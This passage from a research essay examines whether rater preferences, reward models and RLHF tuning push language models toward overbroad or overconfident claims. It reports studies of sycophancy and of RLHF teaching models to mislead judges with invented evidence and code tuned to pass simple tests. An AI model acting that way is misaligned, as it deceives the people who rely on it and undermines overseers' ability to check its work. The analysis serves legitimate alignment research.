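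The evidence that voters penalize uncertainty is stronger. Multiplying the Chatbot Arena effects that Movva and colleagues report by how often each feature occurs puts them on roughly the same scale as the "strength" scores from Findeis and colleagues. The result is about −0.05 for both cautious framing (−0.21 × 0.22) and refusing a request (−0.31 × 0.16). Findeis and colleagues also report −0.05 for both acknowledging uncertainty and refusing. Because the two teams used overlapping votes, this agreement tests their methods more than it tests whether voters have these preferences. The figures also don't show how much of the caution that users voted against was polite refusal.

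Not every set of preference labels disfavors hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports on answers to questions about images, rated by an AI judge. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones.

The evidence on certainty therefore partly supports the first premise. Raters clearly reject answers that withhold what they asked for, but the evidence that they reject hedges in otherwise definite answers is weaker. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalize both. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, although the raters may only have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible.

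### When people want to be told what to do

Preferences about advice differ even more between datasets.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Gives concrete, practical suggestions without turning to ethical or philosophical critique | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes actionable steps over abstract advice about mindset | +17 | 15% |
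| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Gives concrete, actionable advice | 0 | 15% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance | +10 | 18% |
| PRISM | Gives concrete, actionable suggestions | −1 | 12% |
| PRISM | Offers generic emotional support instead of actionable advice | +7 | 11% |

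The strongest support comes from Community Alignment, but its rejected answers were often poor replies to the question. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The preferred answer suggested a classic black tuxedo, while the rejected one said sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices and recommended renting or thrift shopping. Preferring the first answer has little to do with overclaiming.

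Nearly all the raters in that dataset seem to prefer practical suggestions. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's coefficient varied from rater to rater. For practical suggestions, the average was 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.22. If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, as their model assumes, about 4% of raters disfavor them. By comparison, they estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, although most strongly prefer lists.

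Elsewhere the preference is weak or absent. Actionable suggestions made almost no difference in PRISM, where people were often discussing their values and had not asked what to do. Reddit readers rewarded direct advice, but also anecdotes and encouragement. HH-RLHF raters favoured direct advice over clarifying questions, but in the same data, another feature, asking for clarification instead of giving advice, was associated with a gain of 3 points. Small effects like these may depend on which questions and answers a feature covers.

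Raters are likely to want instructions in answers to health questions. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 Chatbot Arena choices. The most common categories of reason were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%), and a choice could fall into more than one. One of the two most distinctive categories for health questions was "direction", which for computing questions included step-by-step instructions and specific recommendations.

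"Distinctive" means only that the category stood out compared with other topics, and health made up 3.5% of the data. GPT-4o was also told which answer had won when it suggested the reasons. Vodrahalli and colleagues checked its suggestions with 50 people, who selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. But those people were also explaining other people's choices, so their agreement shows that the reasons are plausible, not that the voters had them in mind.

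None of these features captures the kind of advice that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as overclaiming. Most people in these datasets who received practical suggestions had probably asked for some. Raters often prefer usable answers, but this does not mean they would favour "youths should take dulaglutide" in a summary of a trial that made no such recommendation. The models in the 2025 experiment rarely added advice of this kind, so there may be little of it for rater preference to explain.

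### Correctness, better models and passing impressions

Under the hypothesis, raters choose the more decisive answer even when the narrower one is correct. Movva and colleagues cannot test whether raters do this when the narrower answer is correct, because they tried to remove prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. They reasoned that correctness might dominate raters' choices on such prompts and that embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Removing these prompts helps their results show what raters like, but leaves little evidence of what raters choose when the more appealing answer is less accurate.

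All the effects are correlations from regressions that control only for length. An answer that deflects may also be badly formatted or off topic, but the regression attributes the whole loss to deflecting. The coefficients can therefore be misleading. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower win rate, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the answers and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question.

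A correlation may be enough for the rater hypothesis, though, because a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause raters' choices, as Movva and colleagues point out. If raters choose confident answers because those answers are also better organized, a reward model may still learn to reward confidence.

The quality of the underlying models can also distort the picture. A strong model may give fewer evasive answers and also reason better, so that raters appear to reward directness when they are rewarding good reasoning. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, show how to guard against this. On their website, users submit a dataset and a question and choose between complete analyses by two unnamed models. The regression gives each model its own level of strength before estimating the effect of any feature:

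P(A wins) = σ(δ + η_A − η_B + αz)

Here η_A and η_B are the overall strengths of the two models, δ is any preference for the answer in position A, and α is the effect of the feature difference z. In 2,038 votes from 779 users, analyses that took longer and contained more figures and tables still won more often after adjusting for model strength and position. Users most often said they chose the winner because it was "more complete". They could also pick "more accurate", but the form had no option for whether the conclusions went beyond the data. Three AI judges that compared 500 of the same pairs emphasized validation and statistical support more in their explanations than users did.

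A recorded choice also may not express a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes people who gave very different harm ratings to requests with the same meaning. One person rated a request about overriding boron control systems 100 and an equivalent request in different technical terms 0. The paper interprets this as a sign that such people form their criteria on the spot, from whichever words stand out. If raters judge chatbot answers in the same way, "definitely" or "it depends" could sway a rater who has no general view about certainty. To isolate that effect, researchers have to rewrite the same answer in different tones, as experiments on assertiveness do.

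### Scope is missing from the results

No feature that Movva and colleagues describe isolates how many people or situations a claim covers. The closest is whether an answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances, which made no significant difference to raters' choices in Community Alignment. This suggests that raters neither favor nor penalize such answers, at least in conversations about personal choices.

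A rater may even prefer an answer because it states its limits. One Community Alignment answer said that a B1 or B2 level, which is intermediate on the European scale of language ability, was enough for most jobs, but that senior or research positions might need the more advanced C1. The rater praised it for distinguishing between careers and called a competing answer "too strict". One example doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that limits can be useful when they help readers find their own case.

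Other features are only partly about scope. Reddit readers favoured general advice over personal anecdotes by 7 points, and "this works" covers more people than "this worked for me". But in the same data, answers with a long explanation or a personal anecdote gained 29 points. In Community Alignment, answers that took a broad approach without singling out any element gained 3 points, though such answers may be closer to vague than to sweeping.

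Results for precision are equally mixed. Specific, actionable details gained 6 points in HH-RLHF, while leaving out measurements, exact data and links gained 7 on Reddit. Movva and colleagues also used a language model to check five of the datasets for the same 12 general features, including a direct, concrete answer with specific details. Many preferences changed in size or even direction between datasets, but raters consistently preferred direct, on-topic answers. However, an answer can be concrete about what to do and still be careful about whom it applies to.

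Raters may care about scope even though it isn't on the list of features. If two summaries of the dulaglutide trial both leave out the 26-week period, a rater's choice between them can't show whether the rater would have valued it. Even when the answers differ, a change from "controlled" to "controls" probably alters an embedding far less than a refusal or a bulleted list does, so a method limited to 32 features per dataset could easily miss it.

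To measure a preference for breadth, a researcher would have to label which answer makes the wider claim and whether the evidence supports it, then add both labels to the regression. Summaries are well suited to this because the breadth of each claim can be checked against the original text. Zhou and colleagues already searched one summary dataset for hedges, but you cannot tell from a count of words such as "perhaps" that a summary has left out the patients' ages.

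## Whether raters notice errors in assertive answers

Preference data show which answer a rater chose, but not whether the rater noticed its errors. Suppose two raters compare summaries of the dulaglutide trial. One summary is cautious and accurate, while the other states flatly that the drug is safe, which the investigators did not conclude. Both raters pick the second. One noticed the unsupported claim but found the summary easier to use. The other took the firm tone as a sign of knowledge, as the confidence heuristic predicts, and did not look for mistakes.

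### Liking an answer and being misled by it

If a researcher asked the two raters to rate accuracy separately, the misled rater would mark no error. The rater who likes decisive answers would mark the claim about safety as an error and still give the summary a high overall score.

The two raters would also react differently if given extra time and a copy of the trial report. The first already knows about the error, so their choice should stay the same. The second may find the error and switch. Paying raters for correct judgments would also help tell the two apart, because it gives them a reason to set their tastes aside. If paid raters still approve wrong answers, the answers have probably misled them.

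A rater who likes an answer may check it less carefully and so miss an error they would have minded.

### Errors that crowd workers missed

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked people to rate accuracy separately from overall quality. They collected 900 answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Four language models wrote some of the answers, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowd workers checked each answer for ten types of error. Another group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

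A regression then estimated how much each error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it by 0.95 points and a factual error by 0.35. Misrepresenting information from the request, which the researchers call inconsistency, lowered it by only 0.21. People may not mind factual errors much, or the people who gave the scores may have missed them, since different people checked for errors.

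The same experiment also showed that factors other than accuracy can affect a separate accuracy rating. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different request. This made the answer irrelevant but no less factual, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked more factual errors in these answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it affect their other judgments. If so, a rater may mark fewer errors in an assertive answer simply because they like it.

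In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone. A hidden instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic well, or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it did not. Other instructions made the language simpler or more complex. Separate groups of workers judged overall quality, errors and assertiveness in 1,500 answers from five models. To estimate the true number of errors, the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves for each type of error.

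The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the comparison below leaves refusals out.

| Tone of the answers | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

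As the tone became more assertive, the crowd workers marked fewer errors, while the researchers found more. If every error the crowd marked was real, workers caught about 57% of the factual errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. By the earlier estimate, a marked factual error lowers the score by 0.35 points, so an average factual error would lower a cautious answer's score by about 0.20 points and an assertive answer's by about 0.03. These figures are rough and probably too high, since raters who give only an overall score have no list of errors to look for.

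The rise in real errors is less certain than the fall in errors the crowd marked. The researchers' percentages fit counts of about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that chance could produce. The crowd's percentages rest on about 300 answers for each tone, before refusals were removed. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

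Access to a source may do little for raters who have no time to read it. The instructions told these workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and anyone checking a news summary for inconsistency had the original article in the request. But they lacked the time, or a reason, to use these sources. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair.

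Assertive answers scored only slightly higher for overall quality than answers written with no instruction about tone, averaging 3.84 compared with 3.75. Raters plainly disliked cautious answers, which averaged 2.95. This matches the preference data in which plain statements were preferred to those with weakening phrases, and strengthening phrases gave no advantage. Quality and perceived assertiveness were strongly correlated across all the answers, at 0.68, though this may be because better answers sound surer.

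When workers checked for errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected the errors more closely. This suggests that some raters would penalize errors if something drew their attention to them. The result would be hard to explain if raters already noticed the errors and didn't care.

Hosking and colleagues also found that, at a given level of quality, Llama 2 13B, tuned with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, tuned on preference scores by a different method. They call this evidence preliminary, and the two models differed in many other ways.

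### Convincing replies to mistaken users

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied the related fault of sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF for 23 features, including how truthful and how authoritative each answer was. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But answers that GPT-4 judged more truthful also did better, other things being equal, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

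The researchers then wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions. In each prompt, a user states a false belief, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and asks what the assistant thinks. A model wrote a deceptive paragraph supporting the belief and another explaining the mistake. To make the deception as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

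The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the deceptive paragraph above a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the deceptive paragraph, but for the hardest misconceptions the deceptive paragraph still won 45% of the time. The reward model was trained partly on people's choices and partly on AI judgments.

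Sharma and colleagues also had five crowd workers compare each deceptive paragraph with the explained correction. The workers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. They were not the users who held the false belief, so they had little reason to want it confirmed. Liking an answer does not easily explain why they chose the falsehood more often when it was harder to recognize, though it might explain a preference for falsehoods that everyone recognizes.

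The researchers measured difficulty indirectly, using the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. They also warn that a few of the "misconceptions" may be correct, in which case some workers who chose the "wrong" paragraph may have had good reason to. The hardest ones are the most likely to be correct, and they include the claims that learning music helps your thinking and that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease.

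### Training that raised approval without raising correctness

If raters miss errors in convincing answers, tuning a model on their approval might make its errors harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers a model gave before and after tuning.

On one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers tuned one copy of the model with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. On the other task, a different model wrote programs, and the researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

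The researchers recruited 35 people for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and ten students experienced in Python for the programming task. Each task had 250 questions, and the judges did not know which version of the model had written each answer. In the table, "wrong answers approved" covers only the questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
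|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after tuning. In one of the two comparisons on the reading task, the judges were right less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

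The figures also show which mistakes became more common. Let W be the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, and R the share that are right but rejected. The judges' error rate is W + R, and the approval rate is the share of correct answers plus W − R. If correctness stays the same, then

change in W = (change in error rate + change in approval) / 2

For programming, this gives a rise in W of (14.4 + 14.3)/2, or about 14 points, and no change in R. Nearly all of the judges' new mistakes therefore came from approving faulty programs. The same is true of the reading model tuned on Chatbot Arena votes. For the other reading model, W rose by about 11 points and R by about 5, so the judges also rejected more correct answers.

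A preference for decisive answers would not explain these results well, because the judges were asked whether an answer was correct, not whether they liked it, and were paid more for being right. On the reading task, they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. They did not put in less effort after tuning either. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after tuning (558 seconds against 540).

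Wen and colleagues read the answers and found that the models misled judges mainly by means other than tone. After tuning, the reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong choices were more consistent. Before tuning, its answers sometimes began by supporting one choice and ended by supporting the other, which exposed the mistake. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed.

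As a check, the researchers also tuned a model using the true answers as the reward. It became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people much less often. The flawed reward, rather than tuning in general, therefore seems to have caused the problem.

The time limit is the main reason to be careful with these results. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or fragments of words, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read, but the judges had only three minutes. People can answer these questions given enough time, since the correct answers came from groups of readers who had no time limit. The experiment represents hurried rating fairly well, but it may exaggerate how badly raters would do if they took their time.

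### What people do with newer models

All of these studies used models that are now old. Hosking and colleagues tested systems from 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied Claude 2, and the models that Wen and colleagues tuned had only about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Recent experiments use stronger models. They mostly test readers deciding what to believe rather than raters choosing between answers, but they are still relevant to whether people notice errors.

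In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with an assistant built on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend and allowed it to say false things. It was right in all of the first four discussions with some students and wrong in all four with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

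When students got no feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. It won the fifth discussion 90% of the time after being right four times and 89% of the time after being wrong four times. Students felt unsure about those fifth questions. In a later experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and had the assistant argue for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint, "The correct answer is", followed by the wrong option. The table shows how often students switched to the wrong answer.

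| Form of the advice | Earlier advice | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. Students learned to resist an assistant that had misled them, but only when they got feedback. They would have had no reason to resist it if they had only enjoyed its manner.

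Students may have had some suspicion of the errors, though. In the earlier experiment without feedback, they rated on a seven-point scale how often the assistant had been wrong. The average was 3.0 for the assistant that had been right four times and 4.0 for the one that had been wrong four times. They had partly noticed the difference but still followed both assistants equally. A rater may likewise report doubts about an answer and still choose it, so asking raters about accuracy can reveal doubts that their choices don't show.

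Students' prior knowledge also helped. In their first discussion, about a question they felt sure of, an assistant that disagreed with them won 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions they felt unsure about, true and false arguments did about equally well. People seem to notice errors best on subjects they already know, where they need the least help.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that AI models get wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. It made no difference whether people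 asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unprompted.

Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones led people to follow the advice less, answer more accurately and admit ignorance more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Raters always see the model's answers before they judge them. If the effect carries over to raters, someone who would otherwise have known they couldn't judge a medical summary may feel able to judge it because it reads fluently.

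People can also rate a model more highly when it misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than the others did, and reported more trust in AI. Later corrections reversed the effect on their beliefs. A high rating for helpfulness may therefore depend on a false belief that the rater would give up if someone explained the error.

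### Tone, explanation and length are not scope

Several features of an answer can hide its errors, and an experiment that changes one of them is weak evidence about the others. Jones and colleagues used a highly assertive one-line hint, but it persuaded only 17% of students overall, compared with 42% for a conversation. The reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested scored an explained falsehood higher than a bare correction nearly every time. An argument, even a bad one, seems to persuade more than a flat statement. But the assertive answers in the tone experiment were also full answers, so an assertive tone may matter more when it accompanies an explanation.

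*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on chatbots with a friendly manner, which is different from an assertive one. In the experiment, 477 people asked a supposed health assistant a question and got false information. They found the same kind of falsehood more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. A small warning icon was not enough to reduce trust. Nearly half of the participants who had the option to click a button to check the evidence did so, and trust fell only among them. They may have been more sceptical to begin with.

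*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin) reports that politeness made people less likely to accept a chatbot's made-up claims during a difficult quiz. Politeness is not the same as conversational tone, but given the two results, it is risky to assume that every pleasant manner makes readers less careful.

Length has no simple effect either. The crowd workers in the tone experiment preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem, but they marked more factual errors in both short and long answers than in medium-length ones. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment without feedback, longer conversations were, if anything, slightly less persuasive. But students could choose when to stop, so the more doubtful ones may have kept asking questions.

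None of these experiments varied how many people or situations a claim covered. The crowd workers did check for "scope" errors, but the term meant a chatbot acting like a person or offering to do things it cannot do. The "inconsistency" category covers some overly broad claims, since a news summary that drops a limit stated in the article changes the article's information, but it also covers every other distortion, such as a wrong name.

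The misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues used are even closer to overclaiming, because many of them are true claims stretched too far. The hardest group includes "all rocks are solid" and the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational. The truthful reply to a claim like these is also the narrower one, and crowd workers chose truthful replies less reliably when the misconception was hard. But the researchers did not report results for overstretched claims separately, and the sweeping replies came from a model told to deceive.

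Raters may find an overbroad summary even harder to catch than an invented statistic or a wrong date, which they can look up. A summary of the dulaglutide trial that leaves out "through 26 weeks" may contain no false sentence to check. Raters could easily miss the omission whether the summary sounds assertive or cautious.

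## How reward models and AI judges enlarge a preference

Raters who don't notice that a summary omits "through 26 weeks" may still slightly prefer it, perhaps because it reads more smoothly. In preference data, they might choose the broad summary 54% or 58% of the time. A language model tuned on those choices can write broad summaries far more often than that. Reward models can also favour answers that people do not, and in those cases the raters' preferences are not the cause.

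### How tuning multiplies a small advantage

Developers usually limit tuning by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a measure of how far the model's answers have drifted from the starting model's, multiplied by beta (β). A smaller beta lets the model drift further.

Suppose every answer to a prompt is either broad or narrow, and a reward model scores each broad answer g points higher than each narrow one. Let q be the share of broad answers before tuning and p the share afterwards. Tuning looks for the value of p that maximises

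p × g − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first term is the extra reward from broad answers. The rest is the penalty, which is zero when p equals q. At the maximum, the slope with respect to p is zero, which gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × e^(g/β)

Tuning therefore multiplies the odds of a broad answer by e^(g/β). *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which tuning multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

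If raters choose the broad answer 58% of the time, broad answers get 0.32 more points of reward. With a beta of 0.1, tuning then multiplies the odds of a broad answer by e^3.2, or about 25. If 20% of the starting model's answers are broad, the odds rise from 0.25 to 6.3, and the tuned model gives a broad answer 86% of the time. The table gives results for other preferences and values of beta, always starting from 20%.

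| How often raters choose the broad answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 18% | 16% | 7% | 2% |
| 54% | 23% | 26% | 55% | 86% |
| 58% | 26% | 32% | 86% | 99% |
| Two thirds | 33% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

The rows for 47% and 54% use the rough estimates from Clelland and Haigh's headline experiment, where the generic lost narrowly to the past tense and won narrowly against "some". Tuning enlarges a preference whether it is for or against generics. When the preference is this slight, a small error in measuring the raters could determine whether a model nearly abandons generics or uses them most of the time.

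The example assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, that broad and narrow answers differ in nothing else it scores, and that training reaches the best trade-off between reward and drift. Real training may stop well short of that trade-off. The starting model must also write some broad answers already, because training would raise a starting share of 1% to 20% but leave a share of zero unchanged.

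The effect of beta depends on the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every score by some number has the same effect as dividing beta by that number. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different language models. A test that checks only the ranking won't detect the difference.

Some broad answers score much better than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes the effect of this kind of variation, using agreement with a user's false belief as its example. Applied to breadth, the analysis shows that gentle tuning can fail to make broad answers more common even when raters prefer them in most pairs. Suppose raters choose the broad answer 58% of the time in nine tenths of pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where it is absurdly overstated. The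 average gap is then 0.9 × 0.32 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.17 points, so very gentle tuning makes broad answers slightly rarer. Strong tuning makes them more common, because the model can drop the absurd answers and keep the rest. With beta at 0.1, the share of broad answers reaches 85%.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the mechanism. They took many prompts containing a user's mistake and, for each one, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Nobody seems to have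 run the same test with broad and narrow claims.

### A taste for vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of reward models and AI judges with those of people on five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

For each feature, the researchers collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to have more of the feature, and rewrote that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other rather than with the original answer, so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both.

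Most of the questions for vagueness were about research on language processing, such as how researchers have studied generating clarifying questions. The vague version had to sound comprehensive by mentioning many aspects without explaining them, while the specific version had to cover the most relevant aspect in more depth at about the same length.

The study used two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people. Both count choices regardless of how far apart the scores are.

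The four reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Lists were the exception, with the models choosing them in 89.5% of pairs and people about as often. The models chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs, and people chose it in fewer than half. For these pairs, the models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

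The three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also differed most from people on vagueness and length. They chose the answer that agreed with the user in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

If reward models only reproduced human preferences, people should have liked the vague answers too. The result therefore counts against blaming raters, but the evidence about people is weaker for vagueness than for the other features. Crowd workers judged the other four sets of pairs, but three of the researchers judged the vague pairs because these required knowledge of the field. The researchers knew what the study was about, and vague answers are easy to recognise. They reported 85.7% agreement, but this figure includes two-to-one votes as two-thirds agreement, so they were unanimous on only about 57% of the pairs that counted.

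The three specialists are also unlike most raters. A crowd worker who knows nothing about language processing might well prefer the answer that covers more topics. The experiment shows that reward models favour vague answers that specialists reject, but not whether ordinary raters would reject them too.

Formatting may explain part of the models' preference. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example pair, the vague answer is a list of labelled points and the specific one is continuous prose. Models that choose lists nearly nine times out of ten might pick such an answer for its layout.

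Vagueness is close to the opposite of overclaiming, so a reward model that favours vague answers might teach a language model to make fewer claims that could be refuted.

### Whether the models enlarged a faint human pattern

Reward models could still have learned this preference from raters if the raters had it weakly. Suppose breadth adds 0.32 points to an answer's score, and two answers differ only in breadth. Raters choose the broad answer 58% of the time, but the reward model scores it higher every time. A weak preference in ordinary data can therefore look strong when the model is tested on matched pairs.

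Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such tendencies in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one answer was formatted as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model could have learned both preferences from these labels.

Vagueness doesn't fit this account. It correlated about equally with the training labels and with the specialists' choices, and the specialists mostly rejected the vague answers. The researchers did not find even a faint preference for vagueness in the training data, but they had GPT-4o mark each answer only as vague or not, so they could have missed differences of degree.

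Most of the training labels also came from AI models, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who assembled the collection, list the source of each part's labels in *Skywork-Reward*. Of the 81,973 pairs, another reward model called ArmoRM labelled 59,539, GPT-4 labelled 8,504, and people labelled the remaining 13,930, or 17%. Nearly half of the pairs labelled by people concern safety, where the preferred answer was a refusal if the request was harmful and a helpful reply if it was not. People's ratings of helpfulness decided the winner in the other 7,221, about 9% of the total. The reward models were trained on a later version of the collection, so their exact mix may have differed a little.

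The patterns in these labels therefore came mainly from a machine. ArmoRM may have inherited its preferences from people, but this evidence doesn't show whether it did. A reward model can also inherit preferences from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different language models differ in their values, even when they are trained on the same preference data. The biases it studies are not about vagueness or scope, but they show that a reward model's preferences need not come from whoever labelled its data.

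### Higher scores for stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a preference that raters are unlikely to have taught directly. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better, and added a line to each answer giving a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They tested ArmoRM and Tülu 2, a language model tuned directly on preference pairs, which can score answers in the same way.

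| First answer against second answer | First answer wins: ArmoRM | First answer wins: Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer, high confidence, against the same answer, low confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Worse answer, high confidence, against the same answer, low confidence | 87% | 59% |
| Worse answer, high confidence, against better answer, low confidence | 59% | 36% |
| Worse answer against better answer, no confidence stated | 8% | 25% |

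Adding two random numbers was enough to make ArmoRM prefer the worse answer most of the time. Quality still had some effect, since ArmoRM rewarded high confidence a little less often on the worse answers. Tülu 2 had a much weaker preference for confidence.

Preference datasets generally don't include confidence scores, so raters had little chance to reward "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2". The reward models may have generalized from confident phrasing in the answers raters chose, or from pretraining text. Leng and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same pairs, so their study doesn't show whether raters share the preference.

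They also compared language models before and after tuning. The tuned models mostly gave confidence scores near the top of the scale, while the untuned models' scores were more spread out. This does not mean tuning always made the models overclaim more. Expected calibration error, a standard measure, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers. Across two models, six sets of questions and two ways of asking, ordinary tuning lowered this error in 13 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 11. The tuned models were often more accurate, which can justify some of the extra confidence.

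Verbal hedges lower an answer's score more consistently. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers to factual and mathematical questions. A good reward model should score a correct answer higher without the hedge and a wrong answer higher with it. All five reward models they tested scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

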